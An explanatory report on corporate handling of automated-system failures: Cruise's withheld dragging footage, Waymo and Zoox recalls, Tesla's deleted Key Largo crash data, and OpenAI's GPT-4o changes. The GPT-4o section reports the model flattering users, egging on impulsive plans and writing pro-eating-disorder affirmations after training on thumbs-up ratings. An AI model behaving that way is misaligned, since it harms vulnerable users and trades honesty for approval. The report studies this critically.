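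A 45-second video from nine cameras showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. By then, an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and had posted this at 3:45 in a channel with 77 employees. More than 100 employees had the information before Cruise began briefing officials that morning.

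Cruise planned to play the video at the briefings, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The same engineer played it each time, often over a poor internet connection.

| Agency | What Cruise showed and told it on 3 October | When it got the complete video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco mayor's office | The video, with connection problems; no mention of the dragging | It asked for nothing further |
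| NHTSA | A video that cut out before the car moved again; no mention of the dragging | That afternoon |
| DMV | The complete video, according to most of the Cruise staff present, or footage ending at the first stop, according to the DMV; no mention of the dragging | 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The complete video, several times; Cruise confirmed the movement when officials asked | They saw it at the meeting |
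| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |

When the video played properly, officials noticed the second movement and asked about it. Two Cruise employees in that meeting were also seeing the video for the first time, and one described the moment as a "jolt of lightning". The plan might have worked with a better connection, but Cruise's staff knew the connection was bad. After the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Nobody called NHTSA to explain what it had missed, though Cruise sent the agency the file at 1:40 p.m.

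An hour later, Cruise filed the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of such a crash. On the form, NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the report, and the lawyer who had noticed the video cutting out reviewed it. Both this report and the ten-day update described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise first included it in a crash report on 3 November, in another update, after GM had pressed it to do so.

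On 10 October, the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later, Cruise showed it a longer video from six cameras, without the lower front views that captured the impact and the movement most clearly. The DMV insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

Cruise says it offered the CPUC the video during the phone call. The analyst who took the call denied this under oath, and a second employee, who formally requested the footage on 5 October, told the CPUC that Cruise had not offered it at the time of the request or before replying. Some internal Cruise messages from before the dispute support the company's version. Either way, the caller left out the most serious fact about the crash.

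Cruise's staff told journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, and kept saying so for hours after senior leaders knew otherwise.

### Three more weeks on the road

Early in the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it. They thought there was too little evidence to outweigh the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning a very rare combination of events.

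Cruise had some grounds for this position. It counted the accident as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and the chain of events was unusual. But the injury was severe and the company did not yet have a fix. It might also have considered a narrower measure than grounding the fleet, such as making its cars stay where they were after any impact until a person had checked the cameras. Some cars would then have blocked traffic after trivial bumps, but that is much less harmful than dragging someone.

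Cruise's two failures are connected, because regulators didn't have the facts they needed to properly question the decision. A company may be entitled to make the first judgment about its own fleet, but nobody outside the company can correct a bad judgment if it withholds the reason for concern.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October. On the morning of 24 October, Vogt and a colleague phoned the DMV's director to ask for more time, but the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit that day, effective immediately. To have the suspension lifted, Cruise had to explain the cause, show that it had tested its changes, and account for the incomplete disclosure. It could still test cars with a human safety driver.

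Cruise paused its driverless cars in every city on 26 October, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 driving systems, is dated 2 November, although NHTSA gives the filing date as 7 November. By then Cruise had written software that would have kept the car still on 2 October. In a statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International, the company said it had already installed the software in its supervised test cars and would update the driverless cars before they returned to service. Updating the supervised cars first made sense because a safety driver could intervene if the repair introduced a new fault.

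### Three fines for leaving things out

Cruise paid three fines, and all of them were for what it had failed to report.

The CPUC's penalty was the smallest. In June 2024 it settled with Cruise for $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days during which Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay the higher amount. Liedtke (2023) had reported that the total could reach $1.5 million. Cruise also agreed to send collision reports to the CPUC and NHTSA. SFist (2024) reports that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the injured woman an $8 million settlement.

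NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 because the one-day and ten-day reports left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also put the company under supervision for two years. Every 90 days, Cruise had to summarize each material update to its driving software, list known traffic violations and report on its safety measures. This let NHTSA see remote changes, including any that Cruise did not treat as recalls.

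In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record. The company agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the offence included intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

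Quinn Emanuel had reached a milder conclusion ten months earlier. It blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its lawyers had read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, none of them regulators. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

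Cruise's admission is not a neutral finding either, because the company made it to avoid a trial. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video before filing the incomplete report, which is some evidence that it was not trying to hide anything. It remains uncertain what people intended in the meetings. The written report is easier to judge, because a bad connection cannot explain why it omitted the dragging.

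### Waymo's recalls, and Zoox's

Waymo has usually fixed its cars before filing a recall. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Waymo had updated its fleet by mid-January 2024 and filed its first recall in February. It filed further recalls after a collision with a utility pole in 2024 and a series of collisions with gates and chains. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. It had finished installing a fix in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations afterwards.

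The two recalls of spring 2026 began with restrictions on where or when the cars could drive. In mid-May, Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars after two had entered flooded streets. WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) reports that the company had added temporary weather restrictions to the software before 20 April, weeks ahead of the recall.

The June recall was the second in just over a month. It followed more than a dozen incidents in Arizona and California, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

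| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee meets and restricts freeway driving until the company has improved its awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again, this time until Waymo has found and addressed the root causes |
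| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing the new software |
| 17 June | Date of the recall filing |
| 25 June | Cars begin returning to freeways |
| 29 June | Every car capable of driverless operation has the new software |

Waymo acted much faster than Cruise and had a standing committee with the power to restrict the fleet, but its first response still failed. The April measures were meant to help the cars spot freeway closures, but they left a flaw in the driving software. The cars could still give too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or fail to recognize the construction zone at all. The restriction was a sound way to contain the problem, but Waymo lifted it before the software was fully repaired. In May, the committee made lifting the restriction depend on fixing the cause, which is a better test than whether the company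 has taken some action.

The version of the recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June described a future remedy only in general terms. Waymo added the details in an update on 2 July. If 17 June was the first submission, Waymo filed seven working days after the board's decision, two more than the general recall duty allows. The delay didn't put anyone at risk, since the cars were already off the freeways.

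Elliot Slade, a Waymo passenger, told reporters that his car "started freaking out" as it approached the merging lanes (The Washington Times, 2026). The recall rules did little for people like him, because the duty to notify covers owners, not passengers. Passengers had to rely on the news or on Waymo's goodwill for information. A notice in the app to anyone whose ride had entered a construction zone would cost the company very little.

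Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, issued a software recall in July 2026 because smoke could confuse its cars. Campbell (2026) notes in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* that NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how its cars respond in emergencies. Waymo's June update also changed how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones.

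### Do fleets get repaired faster?

Fleet operators have a clear advantage in getting repairs to every car. Waymo updated all its driverless cars in 13 days. A Cruise recall in August 2024, over unexpected braking, also reached all 1,194 driving systems, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). Tesla's Autopilot remedy, though wireless, had not reached every car after two years. A small Ford recall for a misaligned radar module has reached 88% of 209 cars, according to *Misaligned cruise control radar module* (2024). The Ford recall is only one example, but such repairs depend on owners bringing in their cars.

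Owning the fleet makes a repair easier to deliver but does not help engineers understand the fault, so a fix can still be slow. Waymo began installing its fix 29 days after the May incidents, while Tesla corrected the faulty Beta 10.3 software in privately owned cars within about two days. The comparison is rough, because Tesla had introduced its fault that weekend and could return to an earlier version, whereas Waymo had to change how its cars weigh one hazard against another.

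The bigger advantage is that an operator can restrict its cars while it looks for the cause. Waymo took its cars off freeways the day after the May incidents. A carmaker can advise owners to avoid a road or switch off a feature remotely, but it cannot simply reassign their trips.

Like carmakers, fleet operators must declare a defect even if they have already repaired it. In the braking case, Cruise met NHTSA in February and May 2024 to show that its updated software worked. NHTSA still asked for a recall in July, and Cruise filed one in August, Smart Cities Dive reports.

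### Stopping a fleet without blocking the city

Grounding a fleet can be dangerous, because the cars have to stop somewhere. Cruise ranked malfunctions by how much driving ability remained. In the middle of the scale, a car could still pull over to a safe place. At the worst level, it stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing, and staff had to fetch it. Several hundred cars stopping this way at once could hold up ambulances and leave passengers in the middle of traffic.

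On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stalled at intersections and added to the congestion. The company later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but there were so many requests that a backlog formed and some cars stood waiting. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

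Nobody had ordered those cars to stop, but a sudden shutdown could overwhelm the remote staff in the same way. An operator should decide in advance how its cars will leave the road. If the fault allows, the operator can stop accepting new rides, let the cars finish their trips, and send them to parking places in stages. It also needs a direct line to the emergency services and enough people to collect stranded cars. The plan must work even if the mobile network or the power has failed, since either failure may be the reason for the shutdown. If the fault affects only some roads or conditions, a restriction like Waymo's freeway ban avoids most of these problems.

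After some faults, even driving to the kerb is too dangerous. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after certain collisions so that they would not stand in traffic, and on 2 October that rule caused the dragging. Firefighters and police at the scene told Cruise's remote operator several times to keep the car where it was. A shutdown plan needs an exception for a car that may have hit someone, which should stay still, even if it blocks the street, until a person has checked around and underneath it.

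## The Key Largo crash: data sent to Tesla and erased from the car

Regulators knew that Cruise had recordings of the San Francisco collision, so they could insist on seeing them. After a fatal Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, the car sent Tesla a similar recording within minutes and then marked its own copy for deletion. When the victims' lawyers asked for the recording, Tesla replied that it had never received it.

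On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV on the shoulder, Insurance Journal reports. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

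### From the car to Tesla's servers

After a crash, a Tesla's onboard computer gathers camera images, sensor readings and vehicle data into one file, which the company calls a snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the computer normally then compresses the file and sends it to Tesla over the air. Tesla's system unpacks it, spreads the contents across several servers, and indexes them by trip and by the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer. Staff can then use the data to make an "augmented video", which shows what the software detected before the crash and the commands it sent to the car.

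McGee's car automatically sent its snapshot to Tesla's servers, which returned an automated confirmation. The car then "unlinked" its own copy. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that court testimony described this as standard practice for Teslas.

When a computer unlinks a file, it removes the directory entry that records where the file is stored and marks the space as free. The contents stay there until the computer writes something over them. Ordinary software can no longer find the file, but an expert who copies the whole memory chip and searches it may still be able to.

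The longer a computer runs after unlinking a file, the more likely it is to overwrite the file's data. The snapshot probably survived partly because McGee's wrecked car was no longer being driven and the Florida Highway Patrol kept the car's computers for five years.

### The police investigation

Corporal David Riso, who investigated the death for the Highway Patrol, asked a Tesla lawyer in May 2019 whether he needed a subpoena to get the crash data. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* quotes his testimony from the trial transcript. The lawyer said that a letter would be enough and that he would tell Riso what to write. Riso wrote the letter as instructed, and Tesla sent him the owner's manual and data from the car's entertainment system, including call logs, but not the snapshot.

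The plaintiffs claim that Tesla talked Riso out of asking for the snapshot. His testimony supports part of this, because it shows that Tesla helped word a police request for Tesla's own data. It does not show why the lawyer chose that wording, or whether he knew that Tesla had the file.

In June, Riso took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre, where the lawyer had arranged for a technician to help him. They were the media control unit, which runs the touchscreen, and the Autopilot unit, which held the unlinked snapshot. The technician later testified that he had never been asked to extract data from an Autopilot unit before. He connected the media unit to another Tesla, copied some data onto Riso's thumb drive, and told him the data was corrupted.

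The technician swore that he had not switched on the Autopilot unit that day. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla later withdrew this account because it had found contradictory evidence, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. Riso told the jury that he had never let the evidence out of his sight, but he could not tell by watching the unit what its software was writing or erasing. The visit needlessly put the car's copy of the file at risk, since Tesla could have sent Riso the file from its servers.

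### Tesla's answers in the lawsuit

Benavides Leon's sister, Neima Benavides, sued Tesla on behalf of the estate in April 2021. Angulo sued in August 2022, and the court combined the cases. Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video.

Tesla says it searched diligently. It found footage from the forward-facing cameras and a diagnostic log, but it did not find the snapshot when it searched under the ID numbers of the Autopilot unit and the trip. It concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. It told the plaintiffs that it could not check the car's computers because it understood that the Highway Patrol had them.

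The plaintiffs took the dispute to a magistrate judge, who told Tesla in March 2024 to produce any further log data and augmented videos that existed. The two sides could not agree on how to put this into a written order. At another hearing in May, Tesla said it had already handed over all the log data it had.

Tesla's search could not support its conclusion. A file may be missing from an index because it never arrived, or because something later happened to the file or its index entry. A record of incoming transmissions could have shown whether the file arrived. Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced server logs showing the file in storage from a few minutes after the crash. The site dates this to May 2025, but the court's order of 14 April already records Tesla's admission that it had the data, so either the date is wrong or the logs came after the admission.

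### Recovering the file

In August 2024, while preparing for trial without the snapshot, the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol. They consulted a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data. By his account, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained, and he objected strongly.

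Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching on the unit starts automatic processes. If the unit connects to a network, it may also download and install new software. All of this writes to the memory and might overwrite the unlinked snapshot, because the computer treats the snapshot's space as free. An update could also replace the software version that was running at the time of the crash.

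The experts made a bit-for-bit copy of the memory chip, including the space marked as free, so that they could search the copy without changing the original. Both sides inspected the computers on 30 October 2024. Tesla recovered more log data from the media unit but did not produce the snapshot.

The plaintiffs' experts recovered all of it. Greentheonly opened a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents on his laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Moore also found the file's name, its path on Tesla's servers and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Investigators can be fairly confident that two copies with the same checksum are identical. Greentheonly did not testify, so Moore explained the recovery to the jury.

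The experts used the data to make their own augmented video, which showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet while planning a path straight through the parked SUV. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. The plaintiffs also claimed that log data, which Tesla had also been slow to produce, showed the radar picking up the SUV from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact.

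Joel Smith, Tesla's trial lawyer, argued that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that it showed the car failing to warn McGee that the road was ending.

Smith told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding evidence that was so useful to it. This argument is reasonable, but it is weakened because Tesla did not call the data helpful until its opponents had recovered it. Schreiber claimed at trial that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis of the crash. If true, this would badly damage Tesla's account, but the claim comes from the plaintiffs, and the court's sanctions order contains no such finding.

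### Negligence or concealment

After the experts showed that Tesla had received the snapshot, the plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish the company by either deciding the whole case in their favour or treating it as proven that Autopilot was defective. They alleged that someone at Tesla had deliberately tried to delete the server copy, that Tesla had steered Riso away from that copy, and that Tesla had tried to delete or overwrite the copy in the car once the plaintiffs had the computers.

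Tesla admitted it had held the data since before the lawsuit began. It said it had never encountered such circumstances and called its failure to produce the file a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Smith later told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

Judge Bloom refused both requests. To impose penalties that severe, she had to find that Tesla had acted wilfully or in bad faith, that it had harmed the plaintiffs' case, and that a lesser penalty would not be enough. She was "not persuaded" that Tesla had wilfully withheld information or deliberately tried to destroy evidence. But she found Tesla negligent for failing to locate and produce the data on time, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs.

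She also found that the delay had not significantly harmed the plaintiffs' case, because they had all the data three months before trial. But they had it only because their own experts had recovered it. If an update had overwritten the file in the car, they would have gone to trial without it and struggled to prove that Tesla had ever received it. Courts can impose sanctions for lost electronic evidence only after someone shows that the evidence existed.

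Nobody has publicly explained what went wrong on Tesla's servers. David Shoemaker, a Tesla software manager, testified that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but that he did not know how or why, according to Law360. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Both statements could be true, since an employee can delete a file on purpose without realizing that it is evidence. They are harder to reconcile with the court's statement that the snapshot was on Tesla's servers all along. The employee may have removed the original package or its index entry while the unpacked contents survived elsewhere.

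A judge in a separate Florida case took a harsher view of Tesla in October 2025, in a dispute over internal test reports rather than data from a car. Tesla had been under two written orders since 2023 and produced 123,000 pages of testing documents in July 2025. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the judge found Tesla had disregarded the orders wilfully or deliberately. The finding makes it harder to assume that Tesla's failures to produce evidence are always innocent, though it doesn't prove that the company hid the Key Largo snapshot.

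### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began in July 2025. By then, Judge Bloom had dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. The jury still had to consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and monitored drivers more closely. NHTSA had raised much the same concerns in its investigation of Autopilot.

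In August, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67% responsible. It set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to $243 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

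Tesla says it owes at most $172 million, because a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensatory damages. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the full $129 million, according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025).

The jury did not decide whether Tesla had hidden or destroyed the snapshot, because neither claim required it to, but it heard a great deal about the subject. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses who testified only about this. By Tesla's account, the plaintiffs introduced the evidence to justify punitive damages, and Judge Bloom ruled it irrelevant for that purpose after the jury had heard it. She refused to declare a mistrial or give the jury a corrective instruction, and she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's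 handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects.

So the jurors could treat the missing data as a sign that Tesla knew Autopilot was defective, but we cannot tell from their verdict whether they did. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the press that she thought the punitive damages were due to a cover-up. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman and the lawyer Mike Nelson instead pointed to Autopilot's weak limits on where and how drivers could use it, and to Tesla's aggressive marketing. Neither had worked on the case, and Koopman called his comments a "hot take".

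Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, where two groups supporting Tesla filed briefs on 9 July. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, asked the court to strike out or reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) also disputed that the car was defective. Neither brief lists the handling of the data among the issues. Even if the appeals court considers whether jurors should have heard about the data, it would not need to decide whether anyone at Tesla meant to destroy it.

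### What a car should keep after a crash

Sending crash data to the manufacturer immediately makes sense because a fire can destroy the car's computers, or an insurer may sell the wreck before anyone has examined them. Nelson has handled cases in which the parts ended up "strewn all over North America". He advises owners to ask the insurer to hold the car until they know what happened.

Deleting the car's copy as soon as the upload succeeds is harder to justify. Limited storage can be a good reason to delete files about minor events, but the Key Largo file had "collision_airbag-deployment" in its name, so the software had already classed the event as a serious crash. Tesla could have used that classification to protect the file from deletion. It could also have programmed the unit to refuse updates after such a crash until investigators had copied its memory.

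A preservation notice, the formal demand to keep records, would have come too late for the car's copy of this file. The car unlinked that copy within minutes of the crash, and Riso asked for Tesla's help about four weeks later. A car can preserve such evidence only if its maker has designed it to do so.

A copy in the car is of little use if only the manufacturer can read it. Koopman says Teslas also store data, sometimes going back to the day of purchase, on a small memory card behind the dashboard, but its proprietary format makes the data "super painful" to extract. He recommends that nobody touch the computer after a serious crash and that the owner document who handles the card. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could no longer extract the data from a similar crash. Such controls may protect owners against thieves and snoops, but they also make investigators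 more dependent on a company that may be at fault.

People injured by a car should be able to get the crash file through a court, and the police through a warrant or subpoena, in a form that independent experts can read. Giving only owners access would not be enough. Benavides Leon and Angulo did not own the car, had never agreed to Tesla's terms, and had a claim against its owner. An owner in McGee's position may prefer that the data stay hidden. Because the crash file may contain images of bystanders and a record of where the car has been, access should be limited to the crash and not extend to the owner's whole driving history.

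A subpoena helps only if investigators know what to ask for. Riso relied on Tesla's lawyer partly because Tesla knew what the car had recorded and he did not. Carmakers could publish which files each model creates after a crash, where it stores them and how long it keeps them, so that the police could write their own requests.

The car's automatic deletion differs from deliberate destruction because it was standard practice for Teslas and happened before anyone at Tesla could have known that the file would matter in court. There is no good evidence that Tesla designed it to frustrate lawsuits, but the company is still responsible for the design's consequences. Because the car discarded its copy, Tesla needed to take particular care of the one on its servers, at least once the police had told it about a death. After that, even an accidental deletion was a serious failure. A company that knows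 a claim is likely cannot excuse losing evidence by saying that it merely left a routine deletion programme running.

Two inexpensive records would make such disputes easier to resolve. Tesla could log every deletion or transfer of a crash file, with the employee's name and the reason. It could also give the owner and the police a receipt for each upload, with the time and the file's checksum. The car in Key Largo received such a confirmation within minutes, but the plaintiffs needed more than five years to find it.

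## GPT-4o: a rollback, silent rerouting and a retirement

The car in Key Largo held its own copy of the evidence, but a ChatGPT user has little beyond the text of the conversation. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handled text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI rolled back one of its updates in response to users' complaints. It later removed the model, brought it back, diverted some of its conversations to other models, and finally retired it. These later steps set off a protest campaign, under the hashtag #keep4o, that has lasted more than a year.

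### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, finishing the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users found that it flattered them. It also encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

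According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, they rewrote the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying not to cause new faults. The release notes record the reversal on 29 April.

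The new instructions curbed much of the problem within about two days of the full release, and ChatGPT stayed online throughout. The rollback removed some improvements, since OpenAI had also tuned the update to solve science and maths problems better and to choose more sensibly what to remember about each user.

The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

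Several checks before the release missed the flattery. The model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. That trial was very unlikely to expose the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

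OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mostly blamed the company's reliance on short-term feedback, an explanation that *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called "paper thin". OpenAI's second post-mortem is more useful because it admits that staff overrode a warning. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also said it would add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

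OpenAI has kept the last promise unevenly. In June 2025, it published a note when it rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. But in a release note dated 4 February 2026, OpenAI listed a cut it had made to GPT-5.2's reasoning time on 10 January, including in one setting that it had lowered by mistake. By then, users of that setting had had a weaker model for more than three weeks.

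### Removed in August, back within days

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Wu notes that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes how users crowded into an online question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for the model back. Altman agreed that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while OpenAI tracked how many did. The model returned within days, for paying users only. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

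*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts under the campaign's hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice "a huge blow". Another had named it Hugh and wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes similar comments in Japanese, one of them from a user who had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the old model.

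Lai also examined whether it mattered how OpenAI removed the model. Of the 31 posts that described the change with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made arguments about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. This suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by giving people a choice, even if it could not have prevented the grief. But the evidence is thin, because the posts came from 381 accounts, all taking part in a protest, and people who write "forced" may be inclined to write about rights anyway.

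In its release notes, OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a way to simplify ChatGPT into one system that picks the right model automatically. OpenAI faced no emergency that August, so offering both models for a few months would have delayed that simplification without leaving anyone in danger from a newly discovered fault.

### Rerouting sensitive conversations

OpenAI gave safety as the reason for its next change. In August 2025, a family sued the company over a teenager's death. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises weighed heavily on the company. On 2 September 2025, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models take longer to work through the context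 before they answer. The announcement doesn't mention the lawsuit and describes the wider safety work as already under way.

OpenAI gave signs of acute distress as an example of what would trigger the switch. It said that in its tests, reasoning models had applied safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

Later that month, GPT-4o users noticed that some replies were coming from another model. DigitPatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* gives that model's label as "gpt-5-chat-safety". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced. By Turley's account, the trigger was "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers much more than acute distress and could include a recent divorce or a sad scene in a novel. The switch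 applied to single messages, so a conversation could move to another model and back. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

OpenAI had announced the practice in general, but to find out about a switch during a conversation, a user had to suspect it and ask. 量子位 reports that campaigners demanded that OpenAI stop passing off another model's answers as GPT-4o's. Their complaint was practical as well as emotional, because a user who is judging how far to trust a model's advice, or writing a long story with it, needs to know which replies came from that model.

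Any such system will also switch many people who are in no danger. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in a million. A detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would catch 450 real cases and flag nearly 10,000 harmless messages, about 22 for each real one. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease. A high rate of false alarms may be acceptable if a switch does little harm, which depends partly on how much worse the substitute seems to the people who get it by mistake.

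On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5, and began sending it sensitive messages from people who had chosen other fast models. OpenAI said Instant now handled these messages as well as the reasoning model did. The change would have spared users a slower reply, but they still got a model they had not chosen.

### Did it make replies safer?

No published study seems to have measured whether the rerouting itself reduced harmful replies. The closest evidence is a comparison of the models in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for which psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in conversations about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer in those showing emotional reliance on the chatbot, and 39% fewer in those involving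 problems such as psychosis and mania. The experts agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

These large differences support OpenAI's belief that a switch would often help. But the company ran the study itself and selected conversations that were likely to go wrong. The results do not show how often the detector found such conversations in ordinary use, or what happened to people it switched by mistake. OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies in several areas of mental health had fallen by 65 to 80% from the August version of GPT-5 to the new one, but it had changed both the model and the routing in that time.

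OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that Instant's score on a new mental health test rose from 27% in August to 93% in October. The improvement matters because Instant now receives the rerouted messages. The size of the increase is less informative, because OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly.

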